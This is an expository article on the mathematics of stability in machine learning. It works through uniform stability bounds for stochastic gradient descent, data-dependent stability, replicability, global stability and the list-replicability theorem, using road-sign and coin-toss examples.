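# Mathematical tools for analysing the stability of learned models: learning theory, topology and their limits

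## What it means for a learned model to be stable

A learning algorithm takes in examples and returns a model, which then labels new cases, predicts numbers or produces text. In learning theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies such algorithms, stability means roughly that the result changes little when something else changes. Depending on the author, that something else may be one training example, the whole training set, the settings of the training run, the numbers stored inside the finished model, or the case the model has to label. Each choice leads to different mathematics and a different guarantee. Stability matters in practice because if a model's behaviour changes unpredictably between versions or inputs, a test of one version or input is weak evidence about the others.

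### The Copenhagen account

Even specialists' own institutions conflate these meanings. The University of Copenhagen's *New study pinpoints the weaknesses in AI* (2024) announced a proof that, apart from simple problems, no machine-learning algorithm can always be stable. It gave the example of a road sign with a sticker on it. A human driver ignores the sticker, but a self-driving car's software may misread the sign. Amir Yehudayoff, a Copenhagen computer scientist who helped prove the theorem, described the goal this way: "if the input is changed slightly the output will remain almost the same".

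In *Replicability and stability in learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) study a different change, one in which the "input" is the entire set of training examples given to the learning algorithm. They consider running an algorithm twice, each time on fresh examples from the same source, and study how often both runs produce exactly the same model. They prove that for some learning tasks, whichever accurate algorithm is used, there is a data source on which no single model is produced in more than, say, 1% of runs. This change replaces all the data, whereas the sticker only slightly alters the input to the car's camera. The theorem also requires the models to be identical, which is stricter than the "almost the same" in Yehudayoff's gloss. They leave approximate agreement to future work.

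Yehudayoff told the university that the group had not worked directly on cars and that industry cannot use the paper to find bugs. He suggested privacy as a possible application, which is closer to the theorem's origins because researchers first used its form of stability to design privacy-preserving algorithms. The sticker represents a real problem, but the theorem provides no evidence about it in either direction.

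### A small example and the basic terms

Suppose a program must tell stop signs from other signs using only their redness, measured from 0 to 10. Every redness is equally likely, and a sign is a stop sign exactly when its redness is 6 or more. The program's designer does not know this, but she has five correctly labelled signs. Those with redness 1, 3 and 5 are labelled "other", and those with redness 8 and 9 are labelled "stop".

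These five labelled signs are the training sample. The data source is the process that generates signs and labels, which mathematicians write as a probability distribution $D$. In this example, $D$ combines an even spread of redness with the true cut-off at 6. The designer considers only rules of the form "stop if the redness is at least $c$". Each such rule is a hypothesis, a function from inputs to labels. The set of all these rules is her concept class, the set of labelling functions that she assumes contains the true one. Her learning algorithm sets $c$ midway between the reddest "other" sign and the least red "stop" sign in the sample, which gives $c = 6.5$.

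How good is this hypothesis? It labels all five training signs correctly, so its average loss on the sample is 0. On fresh signs it errs whenever the redness lies between 6 and 6.5, which happens 5% of the time. That 5% is its population loss, in symbols

$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y],$$

the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives a random example $x$ something other than its label $y$. The generalization gap is the population loss minus the average loss on the training sample, so here it is also 5 percentage points. In practice nobody can compute the population loss exactly, because nobody knows $D$, and much of learning theory consists of ways to bound the gap without knowing it.

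The rule with $c = 6$ in the designer's class fits the data source perfectly. Learning under the assumption that some rule in the class does so is called realizable learning. If the sun bleaches some stop signs, so that even the best cut-off mislabels 3% of all signs, a learner can no longer aim for zero loss. Agnostic learning drops the assumption of a perfect fit and requires only that the population loss come within a small margin of the best that any function in the class achieves, in this case 3%. The class then serves as a benchmark for the learner rather than an assumption about the data. Several guarantees in the theory of stability hold in the realizable setting but fail in the agnostic one.

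The VC dimension measures how flexible a concept class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A cut-off rule can give a single sign either label, but with two signs of different redness it can never label the duller one "stop" and the redder one "other", so the VC dimension of cut-off rules is 1. If bands are also allowed ("stop if the redness lies between $a$ and $b$"), two such signs can be labelled in all four ways. With three signs, no band contains the outer two and misses the middle one, so the VC dimension of bands is 2. The number of examples that guarantees accurate learning grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

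Unlike the VC dimension, which describes a class of functions, the Lipschitz constant describes a single function. It is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Many classifiers compute a score and then turn it into a label. Suppose the score is a sign's redness minus 6.5, and the label is "stop" when the score is zero or more. The score has Lipschitz constant 1 because it changes by exactly as much as the redness does. A sign with redness 8 has a score of 1.5, so it keeps its label under any change in redness smaller than 1.5. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the constant to 10 and this sign's score to 15, but the safe distance would still be 15 divided by 10, or 1.5. A low Lipschitz constant is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the scores.

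### Five questions about stability

With these terms the five questions come apart, and the road-sign program gives a different answer to each.

If a stop sign with redness 6.2 replaces the training example with redness 8, the algorithm returns $c = 5.6$ instead of 6.5. The population loss hardly changes, falling from 5% to 4%. But a stop sign with redness 6.3, which the old rule mislabelled, now gets the right label, so its loss drops from 1 to 0, the largest change possible. Whether the algorithm counts as stable depends on whether the definition averages the change in loss over signs or takes the worst case. Uniform stability, the strict version, bounds the change in loss on every example.

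Redraw the whole sample. A second designer collects five new signs from the same source, with redness 0.5, 2, 4, 7 and 9.5, and the same algorithm returns $c = 5.5$. This rule errs on signs between 5.5 and 6, again 5% of the total. The two designers have equally accurate programs that disagree about one sign in ten. No accuracy score on its own would reveal this. The 2023 theorem belongs here, and its measure is stricter still, because it counts two runs as agreeing only when they return the identical hypothesis. For a given data source $D$, an algorithm $A$ and a sample $S$ of $n$ examples, global stability means that some fixed hypothesis $h_D$ satisfies

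$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}[A(S) = h_D] \geq \rho.$$

The number $\rho$ must be the same for every data source the definition covers. It may be small. At $\rho = 0.01$, the algorithm returns its most frequent hypothesis in only one run out of a hundred.

A third question is how much the model changes when the data stay fixed but the training procedure varies. The midpoint rule was an arbitrary choice. If the designer had placed the cut-off a quarter of the way up the gap, the original sample would have given 5.75. In a neural network, which computes its output through layers of adjustable numbers called weights, the corresponding choices include the optimizer's step size and the random numbers that set the starting weights. One can also change the weights after training. The road-sign program has a single weight, $c$, and moving it by 0.1 changes the label of 1% of signs. Large networks have up to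 trillions of weights, and the effect of a small change to them depends heavily on its direction and on the weights that training produced.

The fourth question, which the sticker illustrates, is what happens when training is over and only the input changes. If dirt lowers the measured redness of a sign from 6.7 to 6.3, the program with $c = 6.5$ changes its answer from "stop" to "other". Researchers study the worst case of such changes using adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause errors.

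Neither stability under retraining nor stability under changes of input implies the other, so the Copenhagen illustration cannot substitute for the theorem. An algorithm that ignores its sample and always returns $c = 6.5$ is perfectly stable under retraining, but a little dirt still flips the label of a sign with redness 6.6. If an algorithm instead tosses a coin and returns either "every sign is a stop sign" or "no sign is a stop sign", no sticker can change what either model does, but two runs agree only half the time.

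The last question is whether a stable model can be computed. This is easy for cut-off rules, since finding a midpoint takes one addition and one division. It is harder for neural networks, because a proof that an accurate and stable network exists may not include a method for finding one. One result can prove that such a network exists while another proves that no algorithm can compute it.

### Why topology can bear on algorithms

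Learning theorists have long used probability and combinatorics, but topology is a less expected tool. It studies the properties of a space that survive continuous deformation, meaning stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. Stretching a rubber ring, for example, changes its lengths and angles but leaves it in one piece with one hole. Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* that topology has already proved surprisingly useful in discrete parts of computer science, such as distributed computing and communication complexity.

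The probability that a learning algorithm returns a given hypothesis varies continuously with the data source, even though any single run either returns that hypothesis or does not. If the source shifts slightly, the probability of drawing each particular sample shifts slightly, and so does the probability of each output. Let the distance between two sources be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If that distance is $\delta$, the probability that an algorithm trained on $n$ examples returns any given hypothesis differs between the two sources by at most $n\delta$. With 100 examples and a distance of 0.001, the difference is at most 0.1. This bound holds for every algorithm, even one whose output changes abruptly from one sample to another.

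A simplified version of the road-sign task shows what such continuity can prove. Signs come in only two designs, faded and bright red, and the cut-off can fall below both, between them or above both. At first the source yields only faded signs labelled "stop". Bright signs, also labelled "stop", gradually replace them. Faded signs labelled "other" then gradually replace the bright ones. At each point along this path, some cut-off rule fits the source perfectly, so the learning is realizable throughout.

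Suppose an algorithm returned one accurate hypothesis in more than half of its runs, whatever the source. An accurate hypothesis labels the faded sign "stop" at the start of the path and "other" at the end, so the probability that the algorithm's output labels the sign "stop" starts above one half and ends below it. This probability varies continuously along the path, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals exactly one half at some source. At that source, half of the runs return hypotheses that label the sign "stop" and half return hypotheses that do not, so no single hypothesis can be returned in more than half of the runs, which contradicts the assumption.

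Chase and colleagues derive this limit for cut-off rules from the intermediate value theorem, and the limits in their main result from higher-dimensional analogues of that theorem. The argument does not depend on how the algorithm works inside, so it applies broadly. However, it proves only that a troublesome data source exists, and gives no reason to think that the source resembles any that a practitioner would meet.

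### Who does this work

That worry about worst cases also arises in GENERALIZATION, the European Research Council project that supported Moran's part in the 2023 theorem. The project, based in Haifa, started in September 2022 to study how much data learning requires. According to CORDIS's *Modern Challenges in Learning Theory*, a progress report in the European Commission's research database, traditional theory can be overly pessimistic because real data is rarely the worst case. The project has therefore developed a theory that takes the particular data source into account. The report also lists the use of topology for stability and replicability among the project's results, and describes this as a way to ensure that algorithms are stable. However, the best-known of these topological results are proofs of what no algorithm can do.

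The Erlangen AI Hub, a British project involving six universities, uses geometry and topology to study AI systems. According to the University of Oxford's *Erlangen AI Hub*, it began in 2024 with funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, and is named after the nineteenth-century geometer Felix Klein's Erlangen Programme. The hub's *Our research themes* lists one working party on the stability and reliability of deep learning and another on the topology and dynamics of learning. In *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*, Peter Grindrod, an Oxford mathematician in the hub, connects probability, geometry and topology with the way small perturbations can produce large changes in outcome. He connects optimization, numerical analysis and dynamical systems with convergence and failure during training.

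Methods from physics are used mostly to study training. According to CORDIS, beyond2, another European Research Council project, extends techniques from statistical physics to explain what deep networks learn from complex relations in their data. The project studies learning in general and addresses stability only by implication. There is still a considerable gap between what machine-learning systems can do and what anyone can explain about why they work and when they fail, which the Erlangen AI Hub reports was the subject of its conference in Oxford in September 2026.

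## Replacing one training example

Replacing a single training sign was enough to reverse the road-sign program's answer on some fresh signs. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced uniform stability to measure the worst case of such a change, and showed that it controls the generalization gap. A learning algorithm $A$, possibly one that makes random choices, is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if

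$$\mathbb{E}_A\left[\ell(A(S);z) - \ell(A(S');z)\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

for every example $z$ and every two samples $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ examples that differ in at most one place. Here $\ell(h;z)$ is the loss of hypothesis $h$ on example $z$, and the average runs only over the algorithm's own random choices.

An algorithm that predicts the average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 is very stable, because replacing one number moves the average by at most $1/n$. If the loss is the distance between prediction and truth, $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $1/n$. The midpoint rule for road signs has $\varepsilon = 1$, the worst possible value, although its generalization gap was only 5 percentage points. If an algorithm makes no random choices and every loss is either 0 or 1, then $\varepsilon$ can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm ignores its data. The theory therefore works best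 with graded losses. Bousquet and Elisseeff handle classification by using a real-valued score, which a threshold turns into a label.

### The swapping proof

Let $S = (z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be the training sample, and let $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ be fresh examples from the same source $D$. Let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$. The proof uses the losses of the models $A(S)$ and $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$.

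The model $A(S)$ has never met $z_i'$, so its average loss there, over all draws, is the expected population loss. For $A(S^{(i)})$, the same $z_i'$ is a training example. Since $S^{(i)}$ is just another random sample from $D$, the average loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$ equals the average loss of $A(S)$ on its own training example $z_i$. Averaging over all positions $i$ gives the expected training loss. Subtracting one from the other,

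$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_D(A(S)) - L_S(A(S))\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(A(S);z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)});z_i')\right] \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $L_S$ is the average loss on the training sample. The inequality holds because the two models in each term come from samples that differ in one example.

The derivation uses neither the VC dimension nor the number of weights, which is why the method appealed to people who study networks with more weights than training examples. The equality in the middle shows that the expected gap is exactly the average effect of a swap. Only the last step replaces that average with a worst case over all samples and all examples, and much of the later work tries to recover the precision lost in this step.

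### Two training runs side by side

To apply the theorem to a neural network, one needs a value of $\varepsilon$ for the algorithm that trains it. That algorithm is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step $t$ it picks a training example $z_{i_t}$ at random, computes the gradient of the loss on that example (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights $w$ a little the other way:

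$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla \ell(w_t; z_{i_t}).$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is the step size. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded $\varepsilon$ by comparing two runs of this procedure with the same starting weights and the same random sequence of positions $i_t$. One run uses $S$ and the other uses $S'$, which differs from $S$ at a single position. The bound depends on how large the distance between the two weight vectors, $d_t = \lVert w_t - w_t' \rVert$, becomes.

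The proof assumes that the loss on each example, as a function of the weights, has three properties. It has Lipschitz constant $L$, so moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$. It is $\beta$-smooth, so the same move changes the gradient by at most $\beta r$. It is also convex, or bowl-shaped.

At most steps, with probability $1 - 1/n$, both runs pick an example that the two samples share. Both then descend in the same bowl. In one dimension, the slope at the right-hand point is at least as large as the slope at the left-hand point, so the steps bring the points together or leave their distance unchanged, provided that neither overshoots. A step size of at most $2/\beta$ rules out harmful overshooting. (Networks often train beyond this classical limit, where other mathematics applies.) With probability $1/n$, the runs pick the position at which the samples differ.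 The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but each has length at most $L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$. On average, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}[d_{t+1}] \leq \mathbb{E}[d_t] + \frac{2L\alpha_t}{n}.$$

The runs start together, so after $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $(2L/n)\sum_t \alpha_t$. A bound of this kind, on the distance between the weights themselves, is called argument stability. Multiplying it by $L$ turns distance into loss and gives uniform stability with

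$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

With $L = 1$, 50,000 training examples and 100,000 steps of size 0.01 (two passes through the data), the step sizes sum to 1,000 and the bound is $2 \times 1{,}000 / 50{,}000 = 0.04$. This is a useful guarantee for a loss between 0 and 1. But the bound grows in proportion to training time, and at the same step size it reaches 1 after fifty passes, where it is trivial because such a loss can never change by more than 1. It still improved on earlier guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which covered only a single pass.

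Longer training usually lowers the training loss but raises the bound on the gap, and the guarantee for the population loss is the sum of the two. A penalty on large weights makes a convex loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, and each shared step then pulls the two runs closer together. For steps of constant size up to $1/\beta$, Hardt and colleagues obtain $\varepsilon \leq 2L^2/(\gamma n)$, however long training lasts. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and the other numbers as before, that is 0.004. Bousquet and Elisseeff had already found a bound of the same form for linear predictors with such a penalty, which the lecture notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* work through as an example. Their result applies to the exact minimizer, which stochastic gradient descent generally does not reach.

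### Without convexity

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so two runs near the top of a ridge can move down opposite sides even when they use the same example at every step. Smoothness alone guarantees only that a step on the same example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1 + \alpha_t\beta$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the smoothness constant. With $\beta = 10$ and 100,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound on the total growth is $1.1^{100{,}000}$, a number with more than 4,000 digits.

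Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by shrinking the steps and by exploiting a delay. The step sizes must not increase and must stay below $c/t$ for some constant $c$. The delay arises because the two runs are identical until they meet the example on which the samples differ, and the chance that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. If it does happen that early, the proof concedes the largest possible loss, which it takes to be 1. Otherwise drift can start only after $t_0$, when the steps have already become small. Choosing $t_0$ to balance the two cases gives

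$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{1 + 1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{1/(\beta c+1)}\,T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}.$$

For $\beta = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, with $L$, $n$ and $T$ as before, the bound is about 0.006. The best $t_0$ is about 141. The case where training meets the replaced example before step $t_0$ and the drift after that step each contribute roughly 0.003.

This bound is lower than the convex one, but a network on this schedule hardly trains. The step sizes now sum to about 1.2, down from 1,000. Nearly half of the 1.2 comes from the first 141 steps, when the algorithm has seen less than 0.3% of the data, and the whole second pass adds only 0.07. Raising $c$ to about 83 would bring the sum back to 1,000, but the formula then gives a bound of about 2, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

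This method of proof makes the schedule hard to avoid. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the accumulated growth is roughly $\exp(\beta\sum_t\alpha_t)$. To keep it polynomial in $T$, the sum of the step sizes $\alpha_t$ can grow no faster than $\log T$, which forces steps of order $1/t$. When they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ gave faster training and better test accuracy than steps proportional to $1/t$.

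The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) summarizes the 2015 result as a claim that any model trained for a reasonable time will have a small generalization error. This summary is fair for convex losses, but the worked example shows that, for neural networks, a "reasonable" time allows little training.

Hardt and colleagues also used their analysis to explain several common training practices. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, replaces $\beta$ in the growth factor with a smaller number. Dropout sets random parts of the gradient to zero, which shortens the steps. Gradient clipping caps the length of each gradient, which they present as a bound on $L$. However, the proof uses $L$ to bound both how fast the weights drift apart and how much the loss changes across a given distance between them, and clipping limits only the first.

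### From the average sample to one sample

The swapping proof bounds the average gap over all samples, but a practitioner has only one sample. This average can be small even when the gap is large on some samples, either because those samples are rare or because positive and negative gaps cancel. A high-probability bound limits the gap on all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples.

The classical version of such a bound follows from counting how much each example can matter. Replacing one example moves the population loss by at most $\varepsilon$ and the training loss by at most $\varepsilon + 1/n$. The effects of $n$ independent examples add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total fluctuation is of order $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of one. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) gives the resulting bound for losses between 0 and 1 as

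$$O\left((\varepsilon + 1/n)\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}\right),$$

and points out that it stops being meaningful once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 50,000 examples that threshold is 0.0045. The convex example, at 0.04, exceeds it almost ninefold, and even the barely trained non-convex example fails at 0.0057.

Later proofs removed most of the factor $\sqrt{n}$. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) credits Feldman and Vondrák with nearly optimal high-probability bounds in 2019, in which the gap is of order $\varepsilon + 1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds settle how the guarantee scales as data grows, but they don't justify the figure of 0.04, because with 50,000 examples a single factor of $\log n$ is already about 11.

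### Real labels and random ones

A more basic objection is that uniform stability does not take the labels into account. Its definition covers every possible sample, including samples with random labels, and the bounds above depend on $L$, $\beta$, $n$ and the step sizes, not on the labels. They therefore give the same number for a set of correctly labelled photographs as for the same photographs with random labels, from which a network can learn nothing.

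With coin-toss labels, every classifier errs on half of all fresh examples. If a training procedure fits its randomly labelled sample perfectly, the gap between its training error and its error on fresh examples is one half, and by the swapping theorem $\varepsilon$ must be at least one half. Because $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every possible sample, the same value applies when the labels are real, even if the true gap is then 2%. Standard image networks do fit random labels when trained for long enough, so uniform stability cannot be used to guarantee the accuracy they actually reach.

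Hardt and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the labels matter through their effect on training time. If stochastic gradient descent reaches a low training loss in few enough steps that $\varepsilon$ is small, the model must generalize. It cannot do this with random labels. Suppose every model has a loss of 0.5 on fresh examples with random labels. If the generalization gap is at most 0.04, the expected training loss must be at least 0.46. The answer is logically sound, but it helps only if real labels can be fitted within the number of steps the bound allows, and in the non-convex case that number is too small.

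Data-dependent stability is a more direct reply. It returns to the average in the middle of the swapping proof and asks how much the model changes when both the sample and the replacement come from the actual data source. One version, on-average model stability, requires that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert A(S) - A(S^{(i)})\rVert^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2.$$

Kuzborskij and Lampert derived data-dependent bounds for stochastic gradient descent in 2018, in which, as Chen and colleagues describe them, the local curvature of the loss appears. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, give a bound for convex losses in which the labels matter in a way that is easy to see. For plain stochastic gradient descent with constant step size $\eta$, the expected squared distance between the two weight vectors after $t$ steps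 is at most

$$\left(2 + \frac{t}{n}\right)\frac{8e\beta\eta^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}[L_S(w_k)],$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The sum runs over the training losses along the way. With $\beta = 10$, $\eta = 0.01$, 50,000 examples and 100,000 steps, an average training loss of 0.5, as random labels might produce, gives a typical distance of at most about 0.29. If real labels bring the average down to 0.05, the bound falls to about 0.09. The price is that nobody can evaluate it before training, since it depends on how training goes.

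### Momentum, homogeneous networks and heavy-tailed noise

Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients and moves the weights along that sum. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalization. Lei and colleagues prove that, for the same step size, momentum worsens their stability bound by at most a factor of order $(1-\mu)^{-3/2}$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of the old sum kept at each step. At the common setting $\mu = 0.9$, $(1-\mu)^{-3/2}$ is about 32.

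Their theorem holds for any $\mu$ from 0 up to but not including 1. It requires no Lipschitz constant, but it does require convex, smooth losses and small steps. For the most common form of momentum, with $\mu = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$, the largest permitted step is about 0.00025. The theorem also depends on using the weaker, averaged notion of stability. Attia and Koren had constructed a convex problem on which the uniform stability of a related accelerated method, without random sampling, deteriorates exponentially with the number of steps. The two results are compatible because a rare, specially built sample hardly affects an average. Momentum is used very widely in practice, but the convexity requirement excludes every network with trained hidden layers.

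Ma and colleagues replace the convexity assumption with a symmetry of certain networks. A network is $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a^H$. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, have this property if they contain no added constants. In a two-class problem, the predicted label depends only on the sign of the output, so the length of the weight vector doesn't affect it. A step of size $\alpha_t$ changes the vector's direction as much as a step of size $\alpha_t\lVert w_t\rVert^{H-2}$ would on a sphere of radius 1. When $H = 3$ and the weights shrink during training, a step of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ can act like one of order $1/t$, and the earlier drift argument then applies on the sphere.

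Some of the assumptions are realistic. Ma and colleagues note that normalizing all but the last three layers makes a deep network 3-homogeneous, and they allow for the kinks of ReLU units by requiring only approximate smoothness. But they also assume that the labels are noisy and that the training loss never falls below half of the best achievable population loss. This excludes much of deep learning, because large networks often fit their training sets completely. Ma and colleagues show that some such condition is unavoidable, since a network that fits the noise better than this has a gap between training and population loss that no amount of data removes.

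Another difficulty is the size of the bound, which grows as $T^{m/(m+1)}/n$, where $m$ becomes large when the labels are nearly clean. Suppose the loss on the sphere is at most 1, the best achievable loss is 0.1, and $L$, $\beta$, $n$ and $T$ are as in the earlier examples. Then even with perfect smoothness and the most favourable constant, $m$ is about 173 and the bound is about 1.9. The theorem relaxes the step-size rule, as intended, but does not yet give an informative bound for a case like this.

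Very wide networks offer another way to prove stability without assuming convexity. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model if its weights stay close to their starting values. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) proves uniform stability in this setting for a training method that uses curvature as well as gradients to choose its steps, with tighter bounds for wider networks. The theorem requires smooth activations and an algorithm that keeps the weights inside a fixed region around their starting values, so it does not cover networks whose weights move far from those values during training.

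Chen and colleagues relax an assumption about noise. The gradient on one random example differs from the average gradient, and most analyses suppose that this difference has a finite variance. Measurements on deep networks suggest that very large differences are sometimes too common for that. The new theorem requires only that the average of the $p$-th power of the difference be finite, for some $p$ greater than 1 and at most 2. It covers clipped gradient descent, and also normalized descent, which rescales every gradient to the same length. For smooth, non-convex losses, the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the population loss then differ at the final weights by an expected amount of order

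$$\varepsilon_g + n^{-(p-1)/p},$$

where $\varepsilon_g$ measures how much the gradients change when one example does. Leaving constants aside, with 50,000 examples the second term is 0.0045 for $p = 2$, 0.027 for $p = 1.5$ and 0.16 for $p = 1.2$. Heavy tails thus make data much less effective.

These assumptions are closer to ordinary practice than those of the other theorems, since clipping is common and the loss need not be convex. ReLU networks still violate the smoothness assumption, and for nonsmooth losses Chen and colleagues prove a separate result about gradients averaged over a small neighbourhood of the weights. Both results control the slope of the loss but not its value. If training stops where the training loss is flat, the population loss is nearly flat there too, but both losses may still be high, so the results don't show that the network has learned its task.

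## Retraining on fresh data

A team that repeats a study, or a company that retrains its model on this year's records, replaces every training example, not just one. Theorists who study this larger change usually require the two learned hypotheses to match exactly. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) give practical reasons for this requirement in *Reproducibility in Learning*. Identical outputs stay identical through any later processing, and anyone can test for them by running the algorithm twice.

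### A random grid

An exact match seems very unlikely when the output is a measured quantity. Suppose two laboratories each toss the same fair coin 10,000 times and report the fraction of heads. The two fractions differ by about 0.0056 on average and rarely match exactly. Rounding helps, but only for some coins. If both laboratories divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width 0.1 and report the midpoint of the cell containing their fraction, their reports almost always match for a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. The fair coin sits on the boundary between two cells, so the two reports differ about half the time. Shifting the grid by 0.05 makes the reports almost always match for the fair coin, but puts the 45% coin on a boundary.

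Impagliazzo and colleagues shift the grid by a random amount that both laboratories share. Two fractions a distance $u$ apart land in different cells only if a boundary falls between them, which happens with probability $u/0.1$. An average distance of 0.0056 therefore leads to disagreement in about 5.6% of cases. A fair coin is the worst case because its fractions vary the most.

Making the laboratories agree more often reduces accuracy and requires more data. The midpoint can lie 0.05 away from a laboratory's own estimate, and narrower cells would separate the two fractions more often. At a cell width of 0.1, cutting the disagreement from 5.6% to 1% takes about 318,000 tosses per laboratory, because the average distance between the fractions shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses. A better method would not help much. Any algorithm needs on the order of $1/(\tau^2\nu^2)$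 tosses to tell a coin with heads probability $1/2+\tau$ from one with $1/2-\tau$ while disagreeing with a repeat run at most a fraction $\nu$ of the time. If the runs don't have to agree, about $1/\tau^2$ tosses are enough at a fixed error rate.

Many learning algorithms use their data only through averages of this kind, and rounding each average to a random grid makes such an algorithm replicable. The idea extends to vectors. To learn linear classifiers when every input lies at least a minimum distance from the boundary, Impagliazzo and colleagues average the training points, flipping the sign of those with a negative label, and round the result to a cell in a random partition of the space. The rounded vector gives a crude classifier, and they combine many of these into an accurate one. Their most data-efficient partition is slow to compute, and the faster alternative needs more examples.

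### Three kinds of agreement

Let $r$ be the seed, meaning all the random choices that an algorithm $A$ makes. The algorithm has shared-randomness replicability if, for every data source $D$,

$$\Pr_{S,S'\sim D^n,\,r}[A(S;r) = A(S';r)] \geq 1-\nu.$$

The samples $S$ and $S'$ are independent, but both runs use the same $r$. Impagliazzo and colleagues originally called this property reproducibility, a word that others reserve for repeating an analysis on the same data.

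The hypothesis on which the runs agree may change with the seed. In the coin example, each shift of the grid has its own midpoints. If the shift can be any real number, any particular report has probability zero, so laboratories that each draw their own shift essentially never agree. With a common shift, they agree about 94% of the time.

Global stability does not require a shared random seed. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) introduced it in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* as a step in a proof about privacy. The probability in its definition is taken over both the sample and the algorithm's random choices. A useful learner must also be accurate, so the fixed hypothesis $h_D$ that it outputs with probability at least $\rho$ must have a population loss below a chosen margin $\alpha$. The global stability parameter of a concept class $\mathcal{H}$, written $\rho(\mathcal{H})$,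 is the largest $\rho$ that learners can reach or approach, however small $\alpha$ is.

Even a small $\rho$ can bound the generalization gap of the frequent hypothesis. If an algorithm always fits its $n$ training examples perfectly, it can return a hypothesis with population loss $\alpha$ only when that hypothesis fits all $n$ examples, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. A hypothesis that it returns with probability at least $\rho$ therefore has loss at most $\ln(1/\rho)/n$. With $\rho = 0.01$ and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.0046. It doesn't cover the other 99% of runs, which may return poor hypotheses.

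List replicability closes this loophole. Chase and colleagues, in *Replicability and stability in learning*, require that for each data source there be a fixed list of $L$ hypotheses, each with loss at most $\alpha$, such that

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}[A(S)\in\{h_1,\dots,h_L\}] \geq 1-\delta.$$

The list may depend on $D$ but not on the sample, and enough data must make $\delta$ as small as desired without lengthening the list. The list replicability number $\mathrm{LR}(\mathcal{H})$ is the smallest list length $L$ that works for every $\alpha$.

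The fixed grid satisfies this definition with $L = 2$. After enough tosses, a laboratory's estimate is so close to the true value that it could fall on either side of at most one boundary, which leaves at most two possible reports. For the fair coin, which lies on a boundary, each report comes up half the time, so the global stability of the fixed grid is one half.

*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) treats the common seed as a model of the random seed that practitioners already set and can easily share. Chase and colleagues object that the runs may take place far apart, or that nobody may have recorded the random choices. The definition also requires the seed to be independent of the data, so a team that tries twenty seeds and publishes the one with the most pleasing result loses the guarantee. Fixing one seed permanently for everyone would make the algorithm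 deterministic, and it would then fail on some data sources, as the fixed grid does.

### The reciprocal theorem

For every concept class, Chase and colleagues prove that

$$\rho(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{LR}(\mathcal{H})}.$$

Half of the proof is immediate. If the output almost always comes from a list of $L$ hypotheses, at least one of them must appear in nearly $1/L$ of the runs.

For the other half, suppose an algorithm has global stability 0.31. The new learner splits its sample into many batches, runs the old algorithm on each and counts how often each hypothesis appears. With enough batches, every observed frequency lies within 0.03 of the true probability. The learner keeps the hypotheses with an observed frequency of at least 0.28. These include the hypothesis guaranteed by global stability, and all of them have a true probability above 0.25. At most three hypotheses can have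 a probability that high, so those kept come from a fixed list of at most three. The learner then tests them on fresh examples, discards any that are inaccurate and returns one of the rest.

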